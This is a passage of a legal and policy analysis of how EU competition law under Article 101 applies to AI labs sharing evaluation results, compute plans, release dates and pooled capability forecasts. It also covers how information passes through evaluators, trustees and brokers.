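The labs have a good argument that evaluation results are technical information. The Commission lets competitors discuss non-confidential technical issues relevant to their industry, and few issues are more relevant to AI developers than whether their models could help someone build a weapon. Customers do not buy chatbots for that capability. The version a lab tests may also differ from the one it sells. OpenAI, for example, tests versions that almost never refuse dangerous requests, to measure the most help an attacker could get from the model. The results are approximate too. OpenAI points out that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but cannot establish that it has.

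The labs can add that they already publish much of this information. When it makes a major deployment, OpenAI publishes the scope of its testing, the results in each category and its reasons for going ahead. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, these go further than system cards because they assess overall and marginal risk and explain why the company decided to continue.

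Anthropic's reports can even cover unreleased models. If Anthropic determines that a model it uses internally could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of every model it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Once the analysis is published, a competitor that hears about the model privately may learn little it could not read for itself. But hearing on day one gives it up to a month's advantage over everyone else, and in *Banco BPN* the Court did not accept the argument that information was harmless because it would soon be public.

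The labs' own confidentiality rules can support either side. Anthropic's examples of details that external reviewers may not disclose include a model's architecture, cost and size but not test results, which suggests that it sees the results as less sensitive. But in July 2026 it stopped guaranteeing all regular staff access to unredacted reports, because some information was both important for assessing risk and too sensitive to circulate so widely. The reason may have been security rather than competition. Still, a company that keeps part of a safety report from its own staff would have difficulty claiming that everything in such a report is ordinary technical information.

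An authority could argue against the labs that dangerous abilities are often valuable ones. A model that finds security flaws for attackers can also find them for companies that want to repair them. OpenAI says the biological abilities it tracks can unlock "discoveries and cures" as well as weapons. Its test for self-improvement in effect measures how well the model does a research engineer's job, which many customers would pay for. Self-improvement is probably the closest of the three areas to ordinary product quality. Biological and chemical results are the furthest from it, although a test of whether a model can solve problems in a laboratory may also interest a pharmaceutical company.

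Results about safeguards can be commercially important in the same way. A bank choosing between two models may want to know which is harder to trick into revealing customers' data, and a hospital may avoid a model that refuses too many legitimate medical questions. *Car Emissions* shows that the Commission treats a product's protective features as something firms can compete on. If two labs told each other how strong their next safeguards would be, each would know how much protection it needed to offer to keep those customers.

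A lab can argue persuasively that its test methods are technical information and that results for models already on sale are public. Neither argument helps much with an unreleased model, because what the result shows about the next product matters more than the name of the test. The lab would do better to argue that the result is too vague for anyone to predict what the lab will do. Sharing only whether the model passed a threshold looks less detailed than sharing a score, but it may reveal more about the launch if the threshold determines which safeguards the lab has to build before it can sell the model.

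## Compute plans and release dates

A test result lets a competitor estimate when a lab's next model will arrive. A compute plan can also reveal how large the model after that will be and how many customers the lab can serve in the meantime. A competitor that knows the release date does not need to estimate it. Labs have safety reasons for sharing compute plans and release dates, but these are harder to classify as technical information than a method for testing models.

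### Computing power as production capacity

An AI lab's productive capacity is its computing power, which it needs both to make a model and to run it for customers. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic says that its ability to develop and deploy models "depends on our access to enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

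Computing power limits how large a model a lab can train. The number of operations in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's top speed, the share of that speed it reaches in practice, and the length of the run. Suppose Lab A trains a model on 150,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% of that speed. The run takes about 4.7 × 10^26 operations. To double that, Lab A would need twice as many chips, twice the time or faster chips.

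The other 50,000 chips serve customers. If each can handle 100 users at once, Lab A can serve five million at a time until the run ends. If more arrive, it has to slow the service, limit usage, raise prices or take chips from training. A competitor that knew this could expect Lab A not to cut its prices for three months, because Lab A could not serve the customers a lower price would attract.

A lab's cost of serving customers also depends largely on computing power. Forlini reports that computing power was Anthropic's biggest operating expense in the second quarter of 2026, at $5.6 billion, compared with revenue of $11.6 billion. A lab that knew when a rival's costs were about to fall would have a good idea of when that rival might cut prices.

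### From total spending to the next training run

Anthropic's total spending is public, but a rival would find it hard to use in planning. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's amended filing of 2 November put its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. A further amendment on 10 November raised this to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026.

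Careful readers disagreed about the total in the original October filing. Forlini put it at $542 billion to $567 billion. Kahn (2026) included chip leases and arrived at up to $750 billion in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Mowshowitz (2026) put the total at roughly $800 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

A competitor also can't easily work out how much computing power these dollars will buy. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss partly on $5 billion of computing power bought under short-term commitments, which it said costs much more than comparable capacity under multi-year deals. Two labs with the same budget could therefore have quite different amounts of computing power. The total shows that Anthropic expects to grow for many years, but it doesn't show what the company will be able to do next spring.

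Capacity figures are more useful to a rival when they include dates, and suppliers and outside researchers publish some figures that do. According to the investment research firm 22V Research (2026), the chip company Broadcom indicated on a conference call that Anthropic would need 5 gigawatts of capacity in 2027 and 10 gigawatts in 2028. In *Google Omaha*, an entry in its open database of data centres, the research group Epoch AI estimates that a Google site in Nebraska has the computing power of 199,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It projects that this will rise to the equivalent of 904,000 in the third quarter of 2028, while the power supply for the computers grows by only two-thirds. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers study satellite images, permits and company disclosures, then use models to estimate power, computing capacity and cost.

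A rival can use these figures to estimate when a company will be able to train larger models, but not whether it will. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the Omaha site's user but marks this as speculative. The rival should expect lower prices or looser usage limits if Google used the new chips mainly to serve customers, and a stronger model later if it used them mainly for training.

How a lab divides its computing power between training models and serving customers is more revealing than how much it has. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving its models to customers and $9.7 billion, about four times as much, on computing and infrastructure for research and development. These figures cover only past spending, and research includes experiments as well as large training runs. 22V Research treats the share of computing power that earns money as a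 key variable for Anthropic's future profit margins, so investors have to estimate it too. If Anthropic told a competitor how it would divide its computing power next quarter, the competitor would learn whether Anthropic was about to compete harder for customers or put more into its next model.

The size and start date of the next training run are the most sensitive compute information because they concern a particular product. Companies sometimes publish part of this information. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models and rents computing power to Anthropic, said in its prospectus that Grok 5 is "currently being trained at COLOSSUS II", one of its data centres (quoted in Willison, 2026). Any competitor can look up estimates of that site's capacity, but it would still need to know how many of the chips the run was using, and for how long, to estimate the model's size and when training would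 end.

### When public facts leave something to reveal

A private exchange can reduce uncertainty even when much of the information is public, for instance if the firms share more detail than was published. According to the European Union note, nobody can define a level of detail that is always too low to matter. An authority has to compare what the firms knew after the exchange with what they would have known without it.

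Anthropic's contract with SpaceX shows how much one private detail can add to public information. The public knows from the passage Willison quotes that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, that capacity would increase during May and June 2026, and that either company can end the contract with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic privately told OpenAI that it would use most of that capacity for a single training run starting in January, OpenAI could estimate the size of Anthropic's next large model and roughly when it would be ready, neither of which it could work out from the contract.

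Earlier information can also matter, depending on how quickly a rival can use it. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Satellites can therefore reveal a new site well before it opens, but not before construction starts. If a lab told a competitor about a site before construction started, the competitor would have more time to book scarce chips, or to decide that it could safely expand more slowly.

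Learning a rival's compute plans a week early may be worth very little. Anthropic's October filing put its commitment to Google's cloud service at $114.5 billion, and the amendment a week later raised it to about $121.3 billion. The contract lasts years, so a rival that heard the new figure a few days early would hardly have changed its plans. The press may also report the information first. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* carried Reuters' account of a confidential draft of the prospectus before Anthropic published the prospectus itself. After that, a private hint about the same total would have added almost nothing.

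A private remark can also reduce competitors' uncertainty about a public figure. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* distinguishes between capacity that a company has contracted for and capacity that has power and permits and is running. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the total, almost a quarter, is subject to conditions or rights to end the contract. Competitors have to guess how much of this capacity will arrive, and when. If Anthropic told one of them that a particular site was four months late, that competitor would know something definite about what Anthropic could offer in those months. The delay is information about future capacity, which the Commission treated as sensitive in the smart-card chip case.

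The labs have a good argument about figures that outsiders have already estimated well. If Google confirmed Epoch AI's estimate of the Omaha site's current capacity, a competitor would learn little about Google's next move. Google would reveal much more if it also disclosed which teams used the site and for what.

Anthropic has to give some of this information to its competitors because it rents computing power from them. It warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft may "gain insight" into its computing needs that "could inform their competitive strategies", as Forlini reports. The European Commission's Horizontal Guidelines allow companies to share information they need to carry out a lawful agreement, as long as they share no more than that. Google's cloud business needs to know how many chips Anthropic wants and when, but not which model Anthropic will train on them. Because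 Google and Google DeepMind count as one undertaking, Anthropic would be wise to ask for a contractual barrier between the staff who handle its orders and those who plan Google's own models.

### Four ways to talk about a launch

A release date is the clearest example of commercially sensitive information about AI, because it reveals the timing of a lab's future conduct without the recipient having to infer it from a score or a chip count.

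Suppose Lab A tells Lab B that it will launch a model on 27 July. Lab B could postpone a price cut until then, or it could hurry to launch its own model first. Customers might benefit if it hurried, but Lab A's disclosure could still infringe Article 101. Hurrying could also be the worst response for safety, because Lab B might cut its testing short. Advance notice meant to let a rival object to a dangerous launch could therefore lead the rival to launch its own model sooner.

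Lab A could limit the commercial value of the release date by telling Lab B only an hour before launch. Lab B would then have little time to change its plans, but also too little time to examine the model and raise a serious objection.

Lab A might instead say that it has delayed its launch because its filters against misuse do not work. This seems more clearly related to safety, but Lab B would learn that it will face no new model from Lab A for a while. Lab B could use the extra time to test its own model properly, or to keep its prices high. Lab A can usually give the useful part of the warning by describing the flaw and how to look for it, without mentioning the delay. If a flaw is so serious that nobody would launch a model with it, the description alone would suggest a delay. Lab A could make the delay less obvious by not saying whether it found the flaw in a released model, an unreleased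 one or a research prototype.

Asking whether Lab B will wait is riskier still. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will not slow down on its own and that most measures to slow down would have to apply across the industry. A lab that takes this view has an obvious reason to ask its rivals what they would do. But the European Commission regards it as clearly anticompetitive for a firm to privately tell its competitors that everyone should sell less, or that they should decide together what to do. Public calls to slow down raise separate questions.

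Even if Lab A only asks a question, it reveals that it is willing to wait, at least if Lab B does. Lab B's answer is commercially sensitive either way. If Lab B says yes, the two have probably agreed to limit what they offer their customers, and if it says no, Lab A learns that Lab B intends to go ahead.

Giving notice after a launch carries much less risk because the model's availability is already public. Lab A can explain what its tests found and which attacks worked, and Lab B can check its own models for the same problems. Lab B loses the chance to object before the launch, but it may still prevent the same mistake in a model it has not yet released. Lab A should not disclose when it will lift usage limits, cut prices or open the model to more customers. It should be especially careful if it has released the model only to selected customers, because the general launch is still to come.

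### A date nobody asked for

Suppose a researcher at Lab A messages a friend at Lab B about a new way to trick models into helping with cyberattacks. The researcher adds that Lab A will start its next large training run on 1 March and hopes to launch the model in July. Lab B did not ask for the dates, but if it says nothing, EU law presumes that it will take them into account.

The friend should reply promptly that Lab B does not want information about training or launch plans, and pass the exchange to a competition lawyer instead of forwarding it to colleagues. Lab B should keep the message and the reply, since it may need both as evidence. The lawyer can decide whether to report the disclosure to an authority.

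Keeping the friend out of decisions about launches and prices would be a sensible extra precaution, but it would not replace the reply. Lab B should also save a copy of its plans as they stood before the message arrived. It can still change them, but if it moves its launch from June to August, it will want a record made at the time showing the reason, such as a failed training run.

Lab B can still act on the warning. The lawyer can remove the dates and pass the description of the attack to the safety team the same day. In its reply, Lab B can also say that it welcomes technical warnings as long as they leave out the sender's plans. Otherwise, the researcher at Lab A might conclude that it is safer to send no warnings.

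### What a threshold notice would reveal

Labs may have good reasons to want to know about each other's large training runs. A lab that hears a rival has started training a much larger model can prepare for new kinds of misuse and test its own next model for new abilities. It doesn't need the rival's chip count or schedule to do this. A threshold notice, disclosing only that a run above a stated size has begun, would give it most of the information it needs.

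The table compares what Lab B would learn from Lab A's full plan with what it would learn from a notice with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Both concern the invented run of 150,000 chips for 90 days.

| | The full plan | The threshold notice |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the run | About 4.7 × 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Start of the run | 1 March | On or before the date of the notice |
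| End of the run | 30 May | Not stated |
| Chips left for customers | 50,000 | Not stated |
| Purpose and launch date of the model | Included if the plan covers them | Not stated |

The notice might reveal more than it states, because Lab B could combine it with what it already knows. If Lab B knew that Lab A was using 150,000 chips, it could calculate that the run would take at least 19 days to pass the threshold. More importantly, if Lab A's last few runs had each lasted about three months, and the models had gone on sale two months later, Lab B could estimate from a notice sent on 1 March that the next model would launch around the end of July. The start date is therefore the most sensitive part of the notice, even though the notice does not mention a launch.

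The legal position of such a notice is uncertain, partly because it contains current information. The law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2023) finds that the Horizontal Guidelines leave substantial uncertainty about when the Commission might treat an exchange of current or recent information as a restriction by object. Labs would be safer giving less precise timing in the notice.

In its guidance on information exchanges that regulation encourages, the European Commission gives the example of an EU rule that lets companies share information to reduce animal testing. Even for that purpose, companies must not reveal their market strategy or share technical information beyond what the rule requires. The Commission recommends less frequent exchanges, and ranges or combined figures where possible. Companies can also use a trustee, an independent party that collects each company's data in confidence and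 shares only a combined result.

A trustee could report each quarter how many training runs above 10^26 operations had begun, without naming the labs. If only two labs could afford runs of that size, each could easily identify the other's, so the trustee would need to include more developers or report less often. The AI Act already requires developers to tell the Commission when training passes a set amount of computing power, and these notices don't inform competitors if the Commission keeps them confidential.

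If several labs had each promised to keep their training runs below a certain size, a threshold notice from a lab itself would be weak evidence of whether it had kept that promise. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* proposes satellite images as one of several ways to verify future AI agreements. The images could show whether a lab had enough capacity for a forbidden run, but not how it was using its chips. An independent inspector could examine the lab's records and report only whether it had stayed below the limit, so its competitors would not need to see its compute plan.

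Labs sometimes need to share a date for safety reasons. Suppose Lab A's unreleased model has found a serious flaw in software that Lab B also uses, and Lab A wants Lab B to repair it before criminals can find it with a similar model. Lab B needs a deadline, but one set just before Lab A's launch would reveal the launch date. Lab A could avoid this by giving every company the same fixed period, such as 90 days, for every flaw it reports. If the danger left no time for that, Lab A could set a shorter deadline without saying whether a launch or an attack was the reason.

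## Capability forecasts and the AI Office's pooled estimate

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice promise to estimate when their models will reach the next level of risk, and the Code lets them use forecasts made together with other developers. The Commission's AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories that has discussed pooling these estimates. A lab can easily be wrong about its own research, so its forecast is less definite than a launch date, but the forecast is also partly an announcement of what the lab intends to do.

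### Trends, the industry and a lab's own models

A trend forecast concerns the field as a whole. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by GovAI, estimates that between 103 and 306 models will have used more than 10^25 operations in training by the end of 2028. (Above that amount, the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.) The estimate doesn't show which companies will build the models or when any of them will go on sale. It falls well within what the Commission calls the general state of an industry, which competitors can usually discuss. They should be more careful about the evidence they use, because a lab that supports a forecast of falling training costs with unpublished figures from its last three training runs is sharing its own costs.

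An industry forecast is one company's estimate of when the first lab, whichever it is, will reach a stated capability. A rival can sometimes infer the company's own plans from it, even though it doesn't mention them. Suppose Lab A privately tells Lab B that it doesn't expect any lab in the next two years to build a model that can carry out a major cyberattack on its own. Lab B also learns that Lab A doesn't expect to build one itself in that time. If Lab B hopes to build one in a year, it now has less reason to hurry.

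An early date is harder to interpret. If Lab A expects some lab to succeed within four months, it could mean itself or a competitor. But if there are only three or four candidates, Lab B can rule itself out and may know enough about the others to guess. Seeing Lab A's reasons for its forecast would make guessing easier, particularly if Lab A kept referring to "internal results".

A lab that shares an estimate of when its own models will cross a risk tier also discloses its plans, because the estimate depends on the lab's own decisions about how many chips to use, when to start training and which skills to train for. The companies in the cathode-ray tube cartel likewise disclosed their plans when they shared demand forecasts, because they also decided how much to produce.

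A lab could object that it doesn't control the outcome, because training runs fail and models learn things nobody expected. It may also keep a model that crosses a tier for internal use rather than launch it as a product. The objection is reasonable if the lab's estimate is "between six months and three years", which is hardly precise enough to be strategic under *Banco BPN*. It is much weaker if the estimate is "March or April", especially if the lab's published safety framework sets out what it must do next.

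A forecast about a company can reveal more when the forecaster works there. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, six people forecast whether OpenAI would report a model with at least a medium risk score for autonomy by the end of 2025 (*OpenAI Flags Medium AI Model Autonomy Risk by 2025*). The answer was yes. An outsider's forecast reveals nothing about OpenAI's plans, because the outsider doesn't know them. If one of the six had worked at OpenAI and the others had known this, they might have learned a good deal from that person's forecast.

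### What signatories promise to estimate

Measure 1.1 of the Code's safety chapter requires a signatory's framework to estimate, for each systemic risk with defined tiers, when the company reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The company must justify the estimate and explain its assumptions and uncertainties. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition by one of the vice-chairs who drafted the chapter, reproduces the full text.

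Under the Measure, companies may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may take into account "aggregate forecasts, surveys, and other estimates produced with other providers". They estimate when they will *have* the model, so they need not estimate when they will sell it.

It isn't entirely clear whether "aggregate" applies only to the forecasts or also to the surveys and other estimates. If it applies only to the forecasts, two labs could compare individual estimates and still be within the Measure. That would not help them much under Article 101, because the Code's recital on cooperation makes any sharing of information subject to "compliance with applicable Union law". Labs would be wise to assume that anything they produce together has to be an aggregate.

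Measure 3.1 concerns information that doesn't come from testing a particular model. The possible methods it lists include web searches, expert panels, analyses of other models on the market, and "forecasting of general trends", such as trends in algorithmic efficiency, computing power, data and energy use. A company can therefore prepare its timeline without asking competitors for information. Under Measure 3.5, it must also make its best efforts to gather information for the timeline by monitoring its own models after release.

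However, public forecasts may be a poor substitute for what the labs know. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of its experts' forecasts fell far short of lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Lab leaders may be exaggerating, but they may also know something outsiders don't. If they do, a pooled forecast from the labs would be both more valuable for safety and more commercially sensitive.

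The AI Office already receives the individual timelines, because Measure 1.4 gives it access to each signatory's unredacted framework within five business days of the company confirming it. The public may see only a summary, and only where one is necessary. The Code also makes clear that information about future business activities is subject to change, and that the AI Act's confidentiality rules protect what companies submit. Giving a regulator a timeline in confidence is not an exchange between competitors, but it could become part of one if the regulator passed the timeline on.

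### What the taskforce has discussed

Signatories set up the taskforce to help apply the Code consistently, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Membership is optional, but most signatories joined, as Werner (2026) reports in *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*.

Competition law was already emphasised at the first meeting, in January 2026. In March, the taskforce discussed a pooled and anonymised forecast, published once or twice a year. Once a year might be enough, because the Code requires companies to reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months after putting a model on the market. A second forecast each year would keep the estimates more current but give competitors another set of figures to compare.

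The AI Office does not appear to have decided since then whether to go ahead. Neither of CADE's two summaries of the fourth meeting, on 17 July, mentions the forecast. At that meeting, the AI Office explained how data on the use of released models could support monitoring and the assessment of systemic risks. The same data could also be a source for timelines.

The AI Office also follows AI progress itself. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 the Office gave the AI Act's Advisory Forum an overview of technological developments, covering capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The people who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had complained in a statement on Zacherl's site that nobody at the Office was assigned to monitor the frontier of AI development, and had called for a dedicated foresight unit. Such a unit could produce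 much of what a pooled forecast would offer without contact between competitors, although it would have to rely on public information and on what companies submit in confidence.

### Required by law or merely encouraged

Companies do not infringe Article 101 by doing what the law requires. In *Ladbroke Racing* (1997), the Court of Justice held that the article does not apply if national legislation requires anti-competitive conduct or removes any possibility of competing. It can apply if the law leaves companies free to decide. That case was about national law, but a company has just as little choice when an EU regulation clearly requires the conduct.

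Under the European Commission's Horizontal Guidelines, Article 101 still applies if a law or public authority only encourages companies to share information, or if the companies have discretion over what to share.

A pooled forecast under the Code would be voluntary at every stage. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but they can show they comply without signing the Code. xAI, for example, signed only the safety chapter and has to demonstrate compliance with the rules on transparency and copyright in other ways. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a signatory can withdraw at any time. A company that stays in has to estimate its own timeline, but using estimates made with others is optional under Measure 1.1. The exemption for legally required exchanges therefore does not cover the pool.

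The labs might reply that they can hardly refuse an invitation from their regulator. This argument became somewhat stronger on 2 August 2026, when the AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. In *Asia Motor France* (1996), the EU's lower court accepted that official pressure can amount to compulsion even without a legal duty, but only if it is irresistible, for example when officials threaten measures that would cause substantial losses. An agenda item at a meeting that companies can choose not to attend falls well short of that standard.

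The AI Office's encouragement could still reduce a fine, because the Commission's 2006 guidelines on fines list encouragement by public authorities as a mitigating circumstance. The Commission would also find it awkward to punish companies for filling in a questionnaire from its own AI Office. National competition authorities and courts would not face that difficulty, and customers could still sue for damages. The labs should therefore not treat the AI Office's involvement as permission. They need a forecast that would be lawful without it, which depends mostly on whether competitors can work out the individual answers.

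### How an average gives away an answer

Suppose five labs tell a compiler how many months they think they need to reach the same dangerous ability. They answer 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18, and the compiler publishes the average, 12. Then a sixth lab joins, nobody else changes their answer, and the average becomes 14. The six answers must add up to 84, and the first five add up to 60, so the sixth lab answered 24 months.

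A competitor can work out one lab's answer from changes in the average without knowing the other labs' answers. If *n* labs have an average of *A*, and the average becomes *B* when another lab joins, the new lab's answer is (*n* + 1) × *B* − *n* × *A*. A similar calculation works when a lab leaves. The competitor only needs to know which lab joined or left, which would often be public because the Commission publishes lists of the Code's signatories and the taskforce's members.

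Participating labs can also work out more than an outsider can, because each knows its own answer. In a pool of two, either lab can calculate the other's answer. If two labs join the pool of five at the same time and answer 24 and 10, an outsider learns only that their answers add up to 34, but each newcomer can subtract its own answer to find the other's. At least three labs should therefore join at the same time.

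Real answers would also change between rounds, which makes the calculation less reliable but can reveal delays to competitors. Suppose the six labs with an average of 14 months answer again six months later. If all of them are on schedule, each answer falls by six months and the average falls to 8. If the average falls only to 9, the answers add up to 54 months instead of 48, so the labs' delays total six months. A lab that is on schedule itself, and has heard that one competitor's training run failed, may reasonably conclude that this competitor is six months late.

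Averages can also mislead when each lab reports the time to its own next tier, as Measure 1.1 requires. Signatories define their own tiers, so one lab's six months and another's eighteen may refer to quite different abilities. A lab's forecast also resets when it crosses a tier. If the lab that answered 6 months crosses its tier and expects to take 24 months to reach the next, the average of the six labs' forecasts rises by 3 months. The public might think that AI was slowing down, while a competitor that understood the method might suspect that a rival had just built a much more dangerous model. A pool would work better if all the labs forecast the same ability and kept doing so until every lab had reached it.

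### Rounding, medians and more labs

Rounding the average is the simplest way to make it safer. The table shows what a competitor could infer about the sixth lab's answer of 24 months under different rules if the other five answers stay at 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18.

| What the compiler publishes | Five labs | Six labs | What a competitor can infer about the sixth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact average | 12 | 14 | It answered 24 months |
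| The average to the nearest month | 12 | 14 | It answered between 18.5 and 29.5 months |
| The average to the nearest six months | 12 | 12 | It answered 45 months or less |
| The median | 12 | 13.5 | It answered 15 months or more |
| The number of labs that expect to need a year or less | 3 | 3 | It answered more than 12 months |

Rounding works because the calculation multiplies small errors. When a sixth lab joins five others, an error of up to half a month in each average becomes an error of up to five and a half months in the newcomer's answer. Rounding to the nearest six months hides that answer almost completely. But the compiler would have to keep publishing rounded figures, since a later report with one decimal place would undo the protection.

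Even with many labs in the pool, anyone who has the exact averages from before and after a lab joins can calculate that lab's answer. If 20 labs have an average of 12 months and another joins with an answer of 24, the average rises to about 12.57, which is enough to recover the 24. Rounding the averages hides more when there are more labs. If both averages in this example were rounded to the nearest month, a competitor would know only that the new lab had answered between 12.5 and 53.5 months.

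It may also be hard to find that many labs. The European Commission lists 21 companies as signatories of the Code, plus xAI for the safety chapter, but that chapter applies only to the few that develop the most advanced models. The statement on Zacherl's site says its authors drafted the chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these obligations. The compiler could also invite smaller developers, but if everyone knew they were years behind, a competitor could guess their answers and subtract them, leaving the pooled answers of the same few leading labs. The Commission considers an exchange of aggregated information unlikely to restrict competition unless it takes place between relatively few companies with a large enough share of the market. A pool of leading labs would probably fit that exception.

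Labs could reveal less by giving ranges or probabilities, but only if the ranges were wide. If five labs spread their probabilities over the next two years while a sixth is 90% sure that it will cross the threshold in March, that lab alone adds 15 percentage points to the pooled probability for March. A competitor may recognise the spike as another lab's schedule. Publishing the number of labs in each range can also reveal individual forecasts. If all six expect to cross within a year, the count reveals that each of them does. The compiler could avoid this by using whole years and merging ranges whenever all the answers fall into the same one.

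Delaying publication is a weaker remedy for forecasts than for test results. After a six-month delay, the lab that forecast 6 months should already have crossed the threshold, so its forecast reveals little about its future. But the lab that forecast 24 months still has 18 to go, and its forecast reveals as much about its plans as before. The delay would also harm safety most where the danger is closest, because the public would learn of the shortest timeline only after it had ended.

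The median hides individual answers fairly well, but with an odd number of labs it is some lab's exact answer. In a pool of three, a lab that gave the shortest timeline would know that the median came from one of its two rivals. The median is also hard to manipulate. If the lab that answered 24 months claimed 54 instead, perhaps to make its competitors relax, the average would rise by five months but the median would not change.

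The median is just as insensitive to an honest warning. If the lab that expected to need 6 months now expects to need only 1, the median of the six stays at 13.5. The average falls by less than a month, so heavy rounding would probably hide the change too. The shortest timeline matters most for safety, because society has to be ready for the first dangerous model, not the typical one. But it is also the most commercially sensitive, since it is probably the market leader's schedule. The answers cannot be combined in a way that shows competitors how close the first lab is without also revealing something about its plans.

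### An independent compiler

An independent trustee who compiles the forecasts can at least see the shortest timeline without showing it to competitors. *Key Guidelines in Light of the New EU Horizontal Guidelines*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, describes the use of such trustees as very common in regulatory cooperation. The European Commission recommends that members of a data pool see only their own information and the combined result, and that whoever runs the pool collects only the information it needs. For a forecast, the trustee would need a date range and a level of confidence, but not chip counts or training schedules.

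A compiler also removes the need for the labs to meet. Labs that discussed a forecast together would want to know why one expected to need 6 months and another 18, and an honest answer would probably involve their next training runs. Murphy and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words of explanation from their experts, which shows how much useful material a forecast can produce besides numbers. A compiler could also ask the labs for explanations, but it should summarise only the technical arguments, such as whether better training data will matter more than larger models, and leave out any detail that could come from only one lab.

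None of this changes the arithmetic. A compiler that publishes exact averages of a small and changing group gives away individual answers however independent it is, so it would still need a fixed group, a common question and heavily rounded results. (A private compiler might also be liable itself if it knowingly helped competitors coordinate.)

The AI Office has an advantage over a private trustee because it can already read the individual timelines. It could send signatories a common questionnaire and publish the combined result to everyone at once, so that smaller developers would not be at a disadvantage. Companies would have to trust the Office not to identify them by accident, and would probably want it to explain its method before they answered.

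The AI Office could also act on a short timeline without publishing it. If one lab expected to cross a dangerous threshold within a month, the AI Office could ask that lab privately whether its safeguards would be ready. It could separately advise all developers to start testing for the relevant capability. Competitors might suspect that a lab was close, but they would not know which one or when it would cross the threshold. They would learn even less if the AI Office sent such advice regularly, including when no lab was near a threshold.

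## Information passed through evaluators, industry bodies and investors

A trustee that collects the labs' forecasts and publishes only a combined figure learns a little about each lab and passes on almost nothing, but other outsiders learn far more. Safety evaluators now work inside the labs' offices, an industry body passes warnings between its members, and cloud companies with their own AI models own shares in the labs they supply. If one lab's plans reach another through any of these outsiders, Article 101 can apply to the indirect exchange as it would to a direct one.

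### Three bids for school meals

The leading case on indirect exchanges, *VM Remonts* (2016), concerned three Latvian companies that bid to supply food to educational establishments. One of them asked an outside adviser to help with its tender, not knowing that the adviser was also preparing its competitors' bids. According to the law firm Noerr, the adviser used the prices in the first company's draft to set the second bid 5% lower and the third 5% below the second. Latvia's competition authority fined all three companies, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

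The Court of Justice held that a company is liable for what its employees do on its behalf, even if its senior managers know nothing about it. But it is liable for an independent adviser's conduct only if it directed or controlled the adviser, if it knew of the anti-competitive aims and meant to contribute to them, or if it could reasonably have foreseen the conduct and accepted the risk.

The European Union note to the OECD uses this judgment and two others to explain when each party to an indirect exchange can be liable.

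| Party | When it can be liable |
|---|---|
| The sender | It agreed, openly or tacitly, that the go-between could pass the information on, or intended this, or could reasonably have foreseen it and accepted the risk |
| The recipient | It knew of the anti-competitive aims of the sender and the go-between, and intended to contribute to them |
| The go-between | It intended to contribute to the competitors' common aims, and either knew what they were doing or could reasonably have foreseen it and accepted the risk |

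A company that shares information with an adviser is not liable if the adviser secretly passes it to a competitor and the company could not reasonably have foreseen this. The first Latvian company could therefore defend itself by showing that it didn't know about the adviser's other clients. An AI lab will seldom have that defence, because it usually knows that its evaluator or cloud supplier also works with its competitors. It would instead have to show that it had good reason to trust the evaluator or supplier to keep its information confidential.

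### Helping a cartel from outside the market

A go-between can infringe Article 101 even if it sells nothing on the market where competition suffers. AC-Treuhand, a Zurich consultancy, worked for producers of heat stabilisers who were fixing prices and dividing up customers. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (2015), the consultancy organised and attended the producers' meetings, supplied them with sales data, offered to mediate their disputes and encouraged them to compromise, in return for payment. The Commission imposed two fines of €174,000 on it.

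AC-Treuhand argued that it could not have taken part in the cartels because it did not compete with the producers and had not restricted its own business. Advocate General Nils Wahl largely agreed, but the Court of Justice of the European Union found nothing in the article limiting it to companies active on the affected market. It thought AC-Treuhand's reading would have made it impossible to stop firms from actively helping a cartel. The Court also emphasised that the consultancy knew what its services were for.

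ICAP, a broker, helped banks that were manipulating a yen interest rate, partly by carrying messages between traders. In 2017, the General Court confirmed that a broker can be liable for such help. But it annulled some of the Commission's findings because the evidence did not support them, and annulled the fines because the Commission had not properly explained how it calculated them. The Commission must therefore prove what a go-between knew about each exchange and cannot simply infer this from the go-between's many contacts.

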